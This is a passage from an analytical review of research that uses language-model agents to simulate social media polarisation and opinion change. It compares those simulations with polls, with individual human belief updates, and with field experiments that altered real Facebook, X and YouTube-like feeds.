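- **Mechanism.** A claim about why something happens, for instance that a recommender causes polarisation, also needs tests of the personas, memory, interaction rules, environment and measurements.
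- **Policy.** A claim about what a platform or government should do needs the most thorough audit, because readers may take the simulated effect as a forecast.

How to interpret these tests depends largely on which changes to the simulation should leave the result intact. Writing an agent's persona as bullet points doesn't change the person it describes, so a finding that depends on this formatting is an artefact. A network with more ties between like-minded people represents a different society, and if the result changes there, the researcher only has to limit the claim to certain networks.

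Deleting "You are a strong Democrat" from a persona is harder to classify. It removes a fact about the respondent, but the survey doesn't measure how often that fact affects whom she follows. The persona experiment therefore shows that segregation on the platform depends on how researchers turn survey answers into instructions, but not that party identity is unimportant to real users.

Ye and colleagues agree with the objection that all empirical methods are sensitive to researchers' choices, but reply that other fields have developed ways to check for this, such as repeating an analysis under many reasonable assumptions. They also address the objection that testing every setting with several models would be too expensive for a small laboratory. They suggest testing the choices most likely to affect the particular claim and stating which ones remain untested.

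Other researchers are more optimistic. In a 2025 position paper, Anthis and colleagues called LLM social simulation a promising method and supported its use in exploratory studies. This position is compatible with Ye and colleagues' lowest standard. Michailidis and colleagues, who cite the same paper, also see simulations as a possible complement to research with people. Even the critics accept that a simulation can generate ideas worth testing, but they don't treat a plausible-looking result as a guide to policy.

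The main dispute is over claims about mechanisms. Some critics think simulations should only be used to generate hypotheses, because LLM agents are not people. Ye and colleagues would give a result more weight than that if it held across several leading models when the design changed, but less weight than evidence from people.

The critics have a good point, because models trained on similar text may share the same faults. In Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' tests, every population that started neutral converged. This finding is robust for LLM agents, but it is weak evidence that a neutral public never becomes polarised. Robustness tests can rule out some artefacts, but researchers must compare the agents with people to learn whether the remaining behaviour is human.

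By these standards, the experiments with news agents are exploratory. Zhang and colleagues could support a stronger claim about how outlets persuade readers by repeating the runs, both with and without news, on several models and with more than one persona format. Each model would need its own runs without news, because the agents' opinions may drift differently from model to model.

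## Simulated attitudes compared with polls and with individual people

Some researchers have compared simulated attitudes with polls that cover many years, to see whether a simulated public ends up with realistic opinions. Others have tested whether each change in an agent's attitude is realistic. They recorded how individual people changed their minds after reading a few posts, then asked language models to play those same people.

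### Twenty years of American attitudes to China

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing International Attitudes*, simulated Americans' attitudes to China from 2005 to 2025 and compared them with yearly polls from Pew Research Center. They built about 2,000 profiles by matching respondents to the General Social Survey, a large American survey, with X users of similar demographics. Each experiment used 50 of these profiles. In every simulated year:

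1. The program draws 50 random headlines from that year's news about China for each agent, without naming the publications.
2. The agent picks five and reads the full articles.
3. It compares them with its existing opinions. If they conflict, it can change its view, find a reason to keep it, or decide that the matter is less important.
4. It updates a score from −2 to +2 for each topic in the articles, such as politics or technology.
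5. It answers Pew's question about how favourably it views China, with its previous answer in the prompt.

The simulation has no recommender because the researchers wanted to represent news that people come across in many places, not the feed of a single platform. The agents also don't talk to one another, so the study tests only how reading news changes attitudes.

Americans' real attitudes toward China became much more negative over this period, and in 2023 Gallup reported that a record-low 15% viewed the country favourably. The GPT-4o agents became even more negative. Their results differed from Pew's figures by an average of 28.9% (the mean absolute error).

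The researchers then tried two remedies. In one, an "editor" agent rewrote each article in neutral language. In the other, a "devil's advocate" agent criticised the articles, and the reader received both the originals and the criticism. The criticism reduced GPT-4o's error to 14.3%, which was a bigger improvement than neutral rewriting achieved. It also worked best for Qwen3-14b, a Chinese model, but the error was still 24.9%.

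Sukiennik and colleagues think the critic helps because people also check news against what they already know. A simpler explanation is that the critic pushes the agents' attitudes in the opposite direction from the coverage. It is prompted to give an alternative view that could offset the articles' bias, so negative articles will tend to produce a more positive criticism. The unaided agents were too negative, so almost anything that made them more positive would have reduced the error. A better test would use a topic with negative coverage on which the unaided agents were not negative enough. If the critic only offsets the coverage, it should increase the error there.

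The agents may have been too negative partly because of their instructions. For each opinion score, the prompt included the instruction "you cannot keep the same value as before". A person can read five articles and hold the same opinion as last year, but these agents had to change their score on every topic the articles covered. If the news leaned slightly negative each year, these forced changes would add up.

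The choice of news may also have contributed. About 77% of the articles came from the Guardian, the Financial Times and the BBC, and only 1% from the *New York Times*. The researchers point out that many Americans visit British news sites, but a random draw favours the outlets that publish the most articles about China, regardless of how many Americans read them. Rewriting the articles neutrally cannot correct this, because it leaves their subjects, such as trade disputes, unchanged.

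They also checked whether simulated attitudes changed direction in the same years as the polls. Across four versions of the experiment, Qwen's agents matched 10 downturns in the exact year and GPT-4o's matched 8. With a year's leeway either way, the totals were 17 and 15. Both models did much worse on upturns. The test with leeway is very easy to pass, because random yearly scores with no trend would have a turn in the right direction within a year of any given date about 87% of the time.

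### Swapping the two countries

The fourth version of the experiment swapped references to China with their American equivalents. The agents, who were still American, gave their opinion of the United States. The researchers expected more favourable answers because people usually judge their own country more kindly.

GPT-4o's agents became less negative than in the unaided run. Qwen's agents quickly became very negative, and their error rose to 51.0%, the largest in the study. This figure compares the agents' opinions of the United States with polls about China, so it does not measure realism, and the researchers treat the swap of countries only as a way to expose bias.

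Sukiennik and colleagues suggest that each model favours the country where its developers are based. This fits the results, but testing one model from each country is not enough to establish it. The swapped articles also describe events that never happened, such as Covid-19 first appearing in an American city, and the two models may react differently to implausible news. Still, telling Qwen's agents that they were American did not make them favour America.

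### Adding major events and discussion

A more recent simulator lets agents react to one another. *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) runs 100 GPT-4o-mini agents through the 20 quarters from 2021 to 2025. Every agent receives a list of the quarter's major events, such as summits and new tariffs, and picks 24 news articles from a pool of 100. Agents that respond to the same article form a group and read some of one another's reactions. Each agent then rates its attitude to China from −10 to +10.

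The table shows the average gap between the simulated attitudes and the benchmark.

| Version | Gap |
|---|---|
| Full simulator | 0.58 |
| No group discussion | 0.92 |
| No daily news | 1.10 |
| No major events | 1.24 |
| No events or news | 1.50 |
| Best of eight other models | 1.50 |

The full simulator also followed the benchmark's rises and falls more closely than the other models. Sukiennik and colleagues' simulation was not among those eight models, so the results don't show which of the two is more accurate.

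A bigger problem is that the benchmark is a Tsinghua University database that scores relations between China and other major powers, not a poll. Relations between governments can improve or deteriorate without the public changing its mind. The list of major events is also about those relations, so a close match with the benchmark may show only that a language model can infer the state of relations from a diplomatic timeline.

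Zhu and colleagues also started the agents at five different average attitudes, from −7.6 to +7, and got similar trends each time. If it hardly matters whether the agents start out hostile or friendly to China, the events are probably determining the answers, which is not how one would expect public opinion to work. Zhu and colleagues, however, consider the similar trends a sign of robustness.

The results also depend on the number of agents. The gap was 0.98 with 50 agents, 0.58 with 100, 1.50 with 200 and 1.33 with 500. The researchers attribute the larger gaps to more complicated interactions in large groups. Going from 100 agents to 200 added as much error as removing all the events and news, so the ranking of components in the table might not hold for another population size.

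### Polls the models may have read

Language models learn from newspapers, research reports and survey results, among other text, so their training data may contain the polls that researchers use to score them. This problem is known as contamination. The data may also cover events after the simulated period. If an agent is given news from 2008 but its model was trained on text about 2020, its attitude could become too negative too early.

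In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on old and new polls to look for contamination. They measured accuracy in respondents. A model is worth 23 respondents if its predictions are, on average, as accurate as a poll of 23 random people. On a question that splits 60 to 40, a poll of that size typically misses by about 10 percentage points.

On older surveys, the models were as informative as a sample of between 6 and 23 respondents. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was as informative as 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but only as informative as 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. The General Social Survey is widely cited, so the model had probably memorised some of its results.

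Memorisation can't fully explain the models' performance, though, because they did as well as polls of 7 to 49 respondents on 250 questions that pollsters asked after the models' training had ended. Bang and colleagues attribute the higher figures to most of the new polls coming from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do better.

Zhang and colleagues, who calibrated their MAWM agents against public surveys, give several reasons to think that memorisation does not explain their results. The most convincing is that the agents' round-by-round changes and their reactions to invented news appear in no survey, so a model cannot have memorised them. But this also means that there are no human data to check these changes and reactions against, and the agents' starting opinions could still have been memorised.

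They also argue that the model is unlikely to be simply reciting a percentage, because it answers separately for each persona and is never given a country's overall result. But a model whose training data indicated that few Japanese people think trade raises wages could apply that knowledge to each Japanese persona. Bang and colleagues found that panels of 16 personas did not consistently beat asking a model for the percentages directly, which may mean that both methods draw on the same knowledge.

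Zhang and colleagues also argue that the errors would not differ so much across models and languages if the models were recalling a single public statistic. This is their weakest point, because developers train their models on different texts, and a model may recall a fact in one language but not in another.

The agents' errors would have been a better argument against contamination. On the trade question, their recorded votes did about as badly as an even split between the answers, whereas a model reciting the survey would have done much better. The China study's unaided GPT-4o agents were also too inaccurate to have been copying Pew's results. Contamination would usually improve a model's fit, so a good fit is more reason to suspect it than a bad one.

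Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the only sound test of a simulated trend would be to predict future events. The test would also need a simple forecast for comparison, such as the previous poll. For 44 questions that Bang and colleagues could track, an earlier poll, typically taken 12 days before, was as informative as 286 respondents, while the models on their own were as informative as 18 to 86. A year-old poll would be less accurate than a 12-day-old one, but a simulation of yearly attitudes should at least beat it.

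### Simulating one person at a time

A simulated public can match a poll even if the agents' individual reactions are wrong, because the errors may cancel out. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared agents with the people they were supposed to represent.

The data come from 391 people in the UK who gave their views on three topics: universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and read three comments from a Reddit forum. They then rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of before-and-after ratings.

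Six language models then simulated each participant. The prompt included the same comments, the participant's true starting stance and familiarity with the topic, and a persona with demographic details and personality scores.

| Model | Average difference (person minus agent) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
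| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Of the six models, only Llama showed a statistically significant bias in one direction. A model without such a bias can still make large errors about individual people. GPT-5 Mini had the second-largest errors, but its average difference was the smallest because it overestimated some people's final stances about as much as it underestimated others'.

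A forecast that nobody changes their mind would be a useful baseline. Its average error would equal the average size of people's real changes. If that average were 0.7 points, for instance, only Gemini and Claude would have a smaller average error.

Errors also cancelled out between versions of a statement. Half of the participants saw "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income", and the others saw the opposite claim. People's support for a basic income fell by similar amounts in both groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Support among Gemini's agents fell by 0.54 points after the first wording but by only 0.05 after the second. Their average change was plausible, but the wording affected them more than it affected people.

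The researchers also note that the models may have seen these Reddit comments, and other users' reactions to them, in training. That would probably make the agents more human-like, so the failures are more reliable evidence than the successes, as with the polls.

### Small changes and neutral opinions

Even with the right starting stance, the agents changed their minds more often than the human participants did, but usually by a smaller amount. Many participants kept exactly the same stance after reading the comments, while those who changed sometimes changed a lot.

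Suppose a news outlet's article moves one reader in ten by two points and has no effect on the others. The average change is 0.2 points, the same as if a fifth of readers had each moved by one point. A simulation might get this average right and still suggest that the outlet has a mild influence on many people when it has a strong influence on a few.

For all six models, the distribution of the agents' final stances also differed significantly from the human one, usually with too many agents in the middle and too few who strongly agreed or disagreed.

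The models also failed to predict which comments a participant would find convincing. For every model, the correlation between an agent's ranking of the comments and its human counterpart's was close to zero (−0.04 to 0.02). Part of the difficulty is that the participants disagreed with one another about the comments, so one person's ranking might not have predicted another's very well either. But the models tended to rank the same comments highly whichever persona they were given. A researcher who used them to compare the persuasiveness of two news articles might mostly be measuring the model's own preference.

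### The importance of the starting stance

Pohl and colleagues then withheld the true starting stances. Each model had to guess a participant's starting stance from the persona and the participant's familiarity with the topic, then update it after reading the comments. All six models produced unrealistic starting stances, again with too few strong ones, and showed a significant bias in their final stances.

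The demographic and personality details did not consistently help. When the researchers removed them from three models' prompts but kept the true starting stance and topic familiarity, the average difference between people and agents changed from 0.055 to 0.073 for Qwen and from 0.011 to −0.005 for GPT-5 Mini. Llama was biased with or without the details.

One likely reason is that, apart from one difference between part-time and full-time workers, no demographic or personality measure clearly predicted how the participants' own opinions changed. Political statements may matter more, since removing them from personas greatly reduced party segregation in Michailidis and colleagues' experiments.

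Larger models within the same family generally made smaller errors, but size predicted accuracy poorly across families. For example, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a lightweight model, was more accurate than GPT-5.2.

This is a serious problem for simulations like MAWM, whose personas leave out the respondent's answer to the survey question. The language model therefore has to invent each agent's starting opinion, which is close to the condition in which all six models failed.

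### Simulation drift

Most simulations update agents' opinions more than once. A run may begin with real people's opinions, but by the tenth round the agents start from opinions the model produced. Pohl and colleagues use the term "simulation drift" for the risk that small errors in each update will make these later starting points unrealistic.

In an invented example of how this could happen, half of a population starts at +1.5 and half at −1.5, and real people's opinions would stay there. The simulated agents are slightly biased toward neutrality, so each update moves their opinions 5% closer to zero.

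| Round | Real opinions | Simulated opinions | Simulated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.50 | ±1.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | ±1.50 | ±1.43 | 2.03 |
| 5 | ±1.50 | ±1.16 | 1.35 |
| 10 | ±1.50 | ±0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | ±1.50 | ±0.54 | 0.29 |

After one round, each agent is off by only 0.075 points. A test for directional bias would not detect this error, because half the agents are too low by that amount and half are too high. After 20 rounds, polarisation has fallen by 87%, and a researcher might attribute this drop to the feed or the news when the model caused all of it.

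Comparing the run with a news-free control, as Zhang and colleagues do, removes the drift that both runs share, but the pull toward neutral also shrinks the effect of earlier news. If news moved real people by 0.05 points per round, or 1 point over 20 rounds, the simulated runs with and without news would differ by only 0.64 points under the same 5% pull.

Real drift may be less regular than this, and it may not be toward neutral. The unaided agents in the China study moved too far in a negative direction over about 20 yearly updates, each of which started from the agent's own previous answer. In MAWM, the unchanging personas may limit drift somewhat, but errors can still spread through the takeaways that agents remember.

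Shorter discussions provide some direct evidence of drift. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans discussing 107 topics in groups of four. Over three rounds, each participant wrote short posts and chatted with every other member of the group. The researchers then had language models play the same people in two ways. In one, an agent always responded to what the real participants had written. In the other, the agents continued from their own simulated conversation.

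The errors were consistently larger when agents built on their own conversation, even over only three rounds. The agents also responded too strongly to their partners' opinions. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people but by 0.34 among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. Public posts showed a similar pattern, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

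In one discussion about the news media, a participant believed at both the start and the end that mainstream outlets were biased and untrustworthy. The agent playing this person said it had changed its mind and ended by firmly agreeing that mainstream outlets did a good job.

Training the model on other groups' conversations made it more realistic. Private disagreement then fell by 0.06 instead of 0.34, slightly less than it fell among people, but the errors were still larger when agents built on their own conversation. This training requires records of real discussions, and three rounds are far fewer than 20. For a longer run, researchers could repeatedly survey a group of people who read the same news as the agents. They could then see when the two groups began to diverge and restart the agents from the people's actual opinions.

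## Experiments with human users

LLM agents are unreliable substitutes for human readers, but they can still write the posts, so some researchers have recruited people to use a platform full of simulated users. Others have changed the feeds of people on real platforms.

### People among simulated users

In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) recruited 122 people and gave each a private copy of a platform that resembled X. Thirty GPT-4o-mini agents had already argued there about universal basic income for 10 rounds. The agents' opinions stayed fixed, and they stopped posting before the participant arrived, so participants who commented got no reply. Participants had 10 minutes to use the platform as they normally would and form an opinion.

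Each person saw one of six versions. The agents were either polarised (extreme, emotional and confrontational) or moderate and willing to admit doubt. The posts shown by the recommender were 70% in favour of a basic income, 70% against, or an equal mix. Afterwards, participants rated the discussion from 1 to 5.

| What participants rated | Moderate agents | Polarised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 3.35 | 4.46 |
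| Emotion | 2.44 | 3.58 |
| Focus on group identity | 2.59 | 3.00 |
| Bias | 2.92 | 3.51 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 2.90 | 2.07 |

These differences are large, but they mostly confirm that participants noticed the behavior specified in the agents' prompts. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) presents the same experiment as a validation of the simulation. The experiment does help validate the agents' writing, although one participant thought that all the messages were AI-generated. But these agents never changed their minds, so the experiment can't validate how agents do so.

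The bias ratings are more informative about recommenders. When the agents were moderate, participants rated a feed with 70% favourable posts no more biased than a balanced one (2.68 against 3.02), but they rated the same slant 3.83 when the agents were polarised. People may not notice that a feed is slanted if the posts are polite, though each version had only about 20 participants.

Participants' own opinions did not change significantly. Support for a basic income fell by 0.41 points among those who saw polarised agents and mostly opposing posts, and by 0.10 or less in the other five groups. On average, the polarised versions lowered support by about 0.14 points more than the moderate ones, with a margin of error of about 0.15. The results are therefore compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of almost 0.3 points, which would be substantial for 10 minutes of reading.

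People may respond to tone differently from LLM agents. In the remote-work test, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' agents changed their attitudes much less after a rude post than after a polite one. Donkers and Ziegler's human participants, if their attitudes changed at all, changed them at least as much when the posts were confrontational as when they were not. However, these participants read posts from both sides, so the two tests are not equivalent.

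People were also less active than many simulated users. They averaged seven actions (likes, follows, reposts and comments combined) in 10 minutes, and 19% did nothing. Sarangi and colleagues' agents took 11 to 17 actions on ten posts unless the prompt told them to be realistic. Participants commented more among moderate agents (0.77 comments on average, against 0.28), and they were most active when most posts opposed a basic income. These averages imply 137 participants, not 122, so they need some caution.

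### Switching a real algorithm off, and on

Field experiments often measure affective polarisation, which is hostility toward the other party. Researchers typically ask people how warmly they feel toward each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Affective polarisation differs from the variance of opinions, since two people can agree about tariffs and still despise each other's party.

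*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra et al., 2023) studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For three months, some users had a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their affective and issue polarisation did not change significantly.

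According to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Facebook's algorithm showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. A chronological feed is therefore not necessarily more varied, and switching off the algorithm was a poor test of whether filter bubbles polarise people.

Nyhan and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in the same collaboration with Meta, which owns both platforms. In a trial with 23,377 Facebook users, they cut the treated group's exposure to content from like-minded sources by about a third. This did not change political attitudes either, as the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises. In both trials, the estimated effect on affective polarisation was below 0.03 standard deviations.

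These users had been exposed to the algorithm for years, so it might already have affected them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by switching X's algorithm on for some people and off for others. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand.

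Switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The shift occurred mostly among Republicans and independents. For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02, which was not significant. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

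Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if the users later returned to a chronological feed. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the researchers could compare what both groups' chronological feeds contained afterwards. But people who had chosen a chronological feed may respond differently from those who had kept the default, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

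For active X users, the algorithm reduced the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3%. Zhang and colleagues' MAWM simulation reserves a fifth of each feed for publishers, which is between these two figures. However, real news posts cover many topics, while those in the simulation all address a single survey question.

### Moving hostile posts and adding news

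In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds that X's algorithm produced for 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Participants used X normally for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts down one group's feeds and added hostile posts to another's. Each group had its own control group.

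People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two groups had opposite results. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

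On an average day, the extension pushed down 85 hostile posts per user in one treatment and added only 11 in the other, yet the effects were about equally large. Perhaps a few additional hostile posts cause most of the harm, or perhaps the estimates are too imprecise to compare. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the trial ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five new ranking methods, which changed their desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Across all five methods, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees.

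That reduction is statistically significant, but it is hardly larger than the effects measured on Facebook that count as null results. The Meta trials had margins of error of about 0.03 standard deviations in either direction, so they could have missed an effect of this size. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they appear to.

Two of the five methods had significant effects of their own:

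- **Promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones** reduced affective polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect.
- **Adding news** reduced it by 0.044. This method drew on 95 credible outlets with varied politics, and news made up at most 15% of the resulting feed.

People who got the added news did not score significantly higher on a test of news knowledge, and they reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have been unpleasant or may have displaced posts people valued.

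In Rossi and colleagues' mathematical model, a feed that makes opinions milder also gets fewer clicks. The trial found that a less polarising feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Across the five methods, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, as the model would suggest, but 0.32 more on X.

Levy (2021) tested the effect of particular publishers by randomly offering Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. According to Stray and colleagues, subscribing to outlets from the other side reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, or just under one degree. Levy found no evidence that an outlet's politics changed its readers' political opinions. Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even after they had subscribed. A subscription is therefore a weaker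 treatment than MAWM's rule that every user must receive news.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like video site and recruited 8,883 Americans across four studies. In the first three, participants watched an initial video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, for up to five videos. A balanced recommender offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

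The recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals with the slanted recommender chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with the balanced one, while conservatives with the slanted recommender chose them 12 points less often than conservatives with the balanced one. This is unsurprising, since the shares would have shifted by about 12 points even if people had chosen at random.

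Attitudes barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The slanted recommender had two significant effects, both in the third study. It moved conservatives 0.03 to the right, and it moved moderates whose first video was conservative by 0.05. The choice of first video did influence moderates in some conditions, so the participants were not impossible to persuade.

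A fourth study tested the "rabbit hole" theory, in which recommendations become steadily more extreme, by showing each participant a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Participants whose videos became more extreme ended up with much the same attitudes as those whose videos did not. Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people.

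### Simulated and real results side by side

Several of these experiments have a rough counterpart among the simulations.

| Change to the feed | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Party segregation did not fall (Larooij and Törnberg) | No significant change in polarisation (Guess and colleagues) |
| Promoting constructive wording | Follower ties across party lines rose from 8% to 13% (Larooij and Törnberg) | No significant change in affective polarisation (Stray and colleagues) |
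| Promoting posts that appeal to both parties | More comments across party lines, less toxicity (Törnberg and colleagues, 2023) | No significant change in affective polarisation (Stray and colleagues) |
| Favouring similar views | Variance of opinions 0.72, against 0.64 without recommendations (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues) | Little or no change in attitudes (Liu and colleagues) |
| Adding news | One-sided outlets won over between almost none and half of the opposing vote (Zhang and colleagues) | Varied outlets reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations (Stray and colleagues) |

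The simulation measured who follows whom and the field trial measured attitudes, so the apparent agreement in the first row doesn't show that their results match. The next two rows have the same problem. Real users might also have become more polite and had more contact with the other party without feeling any warmer toward it.

The results in the fourth row are closer than they seem. At equal exposure, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' agents ended up 0.07 further from neutral on average when the recommender favoured similar views, which is 3.5% of the two-unit scale. Liu and colleagues found two significant effects, of 3% and 5% of their scale, although most of their other estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Each agent had read about ten posts, and each of Liu and colleagues' participants had watched up to five videos.

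The last row has the widest gap, but it compares one-sided news with varied news. Levy's experiment matches Zhang and colleagues' simulation better because both offered users outlets with a known slant. Levy's result is consistent with the runs in which simulated attitudes hardly moved, such as Peru's, but not with the largest effect, in Zimbabwe.

A large effect in simulation and a small one in people can both be correct if people see much less of the changed content. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume every recommended post is viewed, but people skip posts. People also hear about politics from television, family and coworkers, while an agent in MAWM gets news only from its feed. If a platform supplies a quarter of someone's political news and an experiment changes 15% of that, the experiment has changed less than 4% of their political news.

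Users' prior exposure to the algorithm also matters. Most simulations start with agents that have no history on the platform and compare runs under different algorithms. The closest experiment with real users is switching an algorithm on for people who have not been using it, the condition in which Gauthier and colleagues found an effect. To imitate the Meta trials, a researcher would have to run the simulated algorithm for many rounds, let the agents build up a network under it, and only then switch it off.

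### Treating a sample and changing a whole platform

A field trial changes the feeds of a few thousand people while their friends and the publishers they read continue as before. Most simulations change the feed for everyone at once. The two kinds of experiment measure different effects, so their results could differ even if LLM agents behaved exactly like people.

Suppose a platform stops promoting angry articles, and people who get the new feed click on them 30% less. If a trial includes 10,000 of a newspaper's 10 million readers, the newspaper's clicks on angry articles fall by 0.03%, which no editor would notice. If the platform changes everyone's feed, those clicks fall by 30%, and the newspaper may well start writing calmer articles. The trial would correctly measure how readers respond to a new selection of the existing articles, but not how they would respond to the calmer ones.

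Friends can amplify an effect in the same way. Let b be the effect of a new feed on someone whose friends keep the old one, and let s be how far a person's attitude moves when everyone around them moves by one point. If s is between 0 and 1, the effects are:

- small trial: b
- whole platform: b / (1 − s)

If b is a 1.5-degree fall in hostility and s is 0.4, changing the whole platform would reduce hostility by 2.5 degrees. This value of s is invented, and none of these field trials measured s.

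Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than the one they measured. They cite evidence that less polarised people like and share less polarising posts, and they think creators would adapt to the new ranking. They also point out that their extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their browsing. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment's design cannot test them, and creators might not adapt in helpful ways. In Lin and colleagues' mathematical model, showing everyone a wider mix of creators made the creators more alike.

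Simulations usually include the influence of friends but leave out how publishers react. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their experiment, where the supply of videos stayed largely the same whichever recommender people had.

A simulation could, however, estimate the difference between a trial and a platform-wide change. A researcher would give the new feed to 5 agents out of 100, then rerun the simulation with all 100 on it. The first run is comparable to a field trial, so if the feed affects the 5 agents as it affects real people, the second run becomes a more credible estimate of the effect of changing the whole platform. The second run would still need publishers that respond to their traffic.

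Experiments with real publishers can randomise publication dates instead of people. King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part in one. Small groups of outlets agreed to publish stories on a chosen policy area at the same time, and the researchers randomly picked which of two weeks they would do it in. Anyone in the country could read or hear about the stories, so the researchers compared the two weeks, and the effect they measured included people passing the news on to one another. Over the week, the stories added about 13,000 Twitter posts on the policy area, or 63% of a normal day's volume, which shows that even small outlets can change what a whole country talks about. Comparing two weeks works for discussion, which responds within days, but would be harder to use for attitudes that take months to change.
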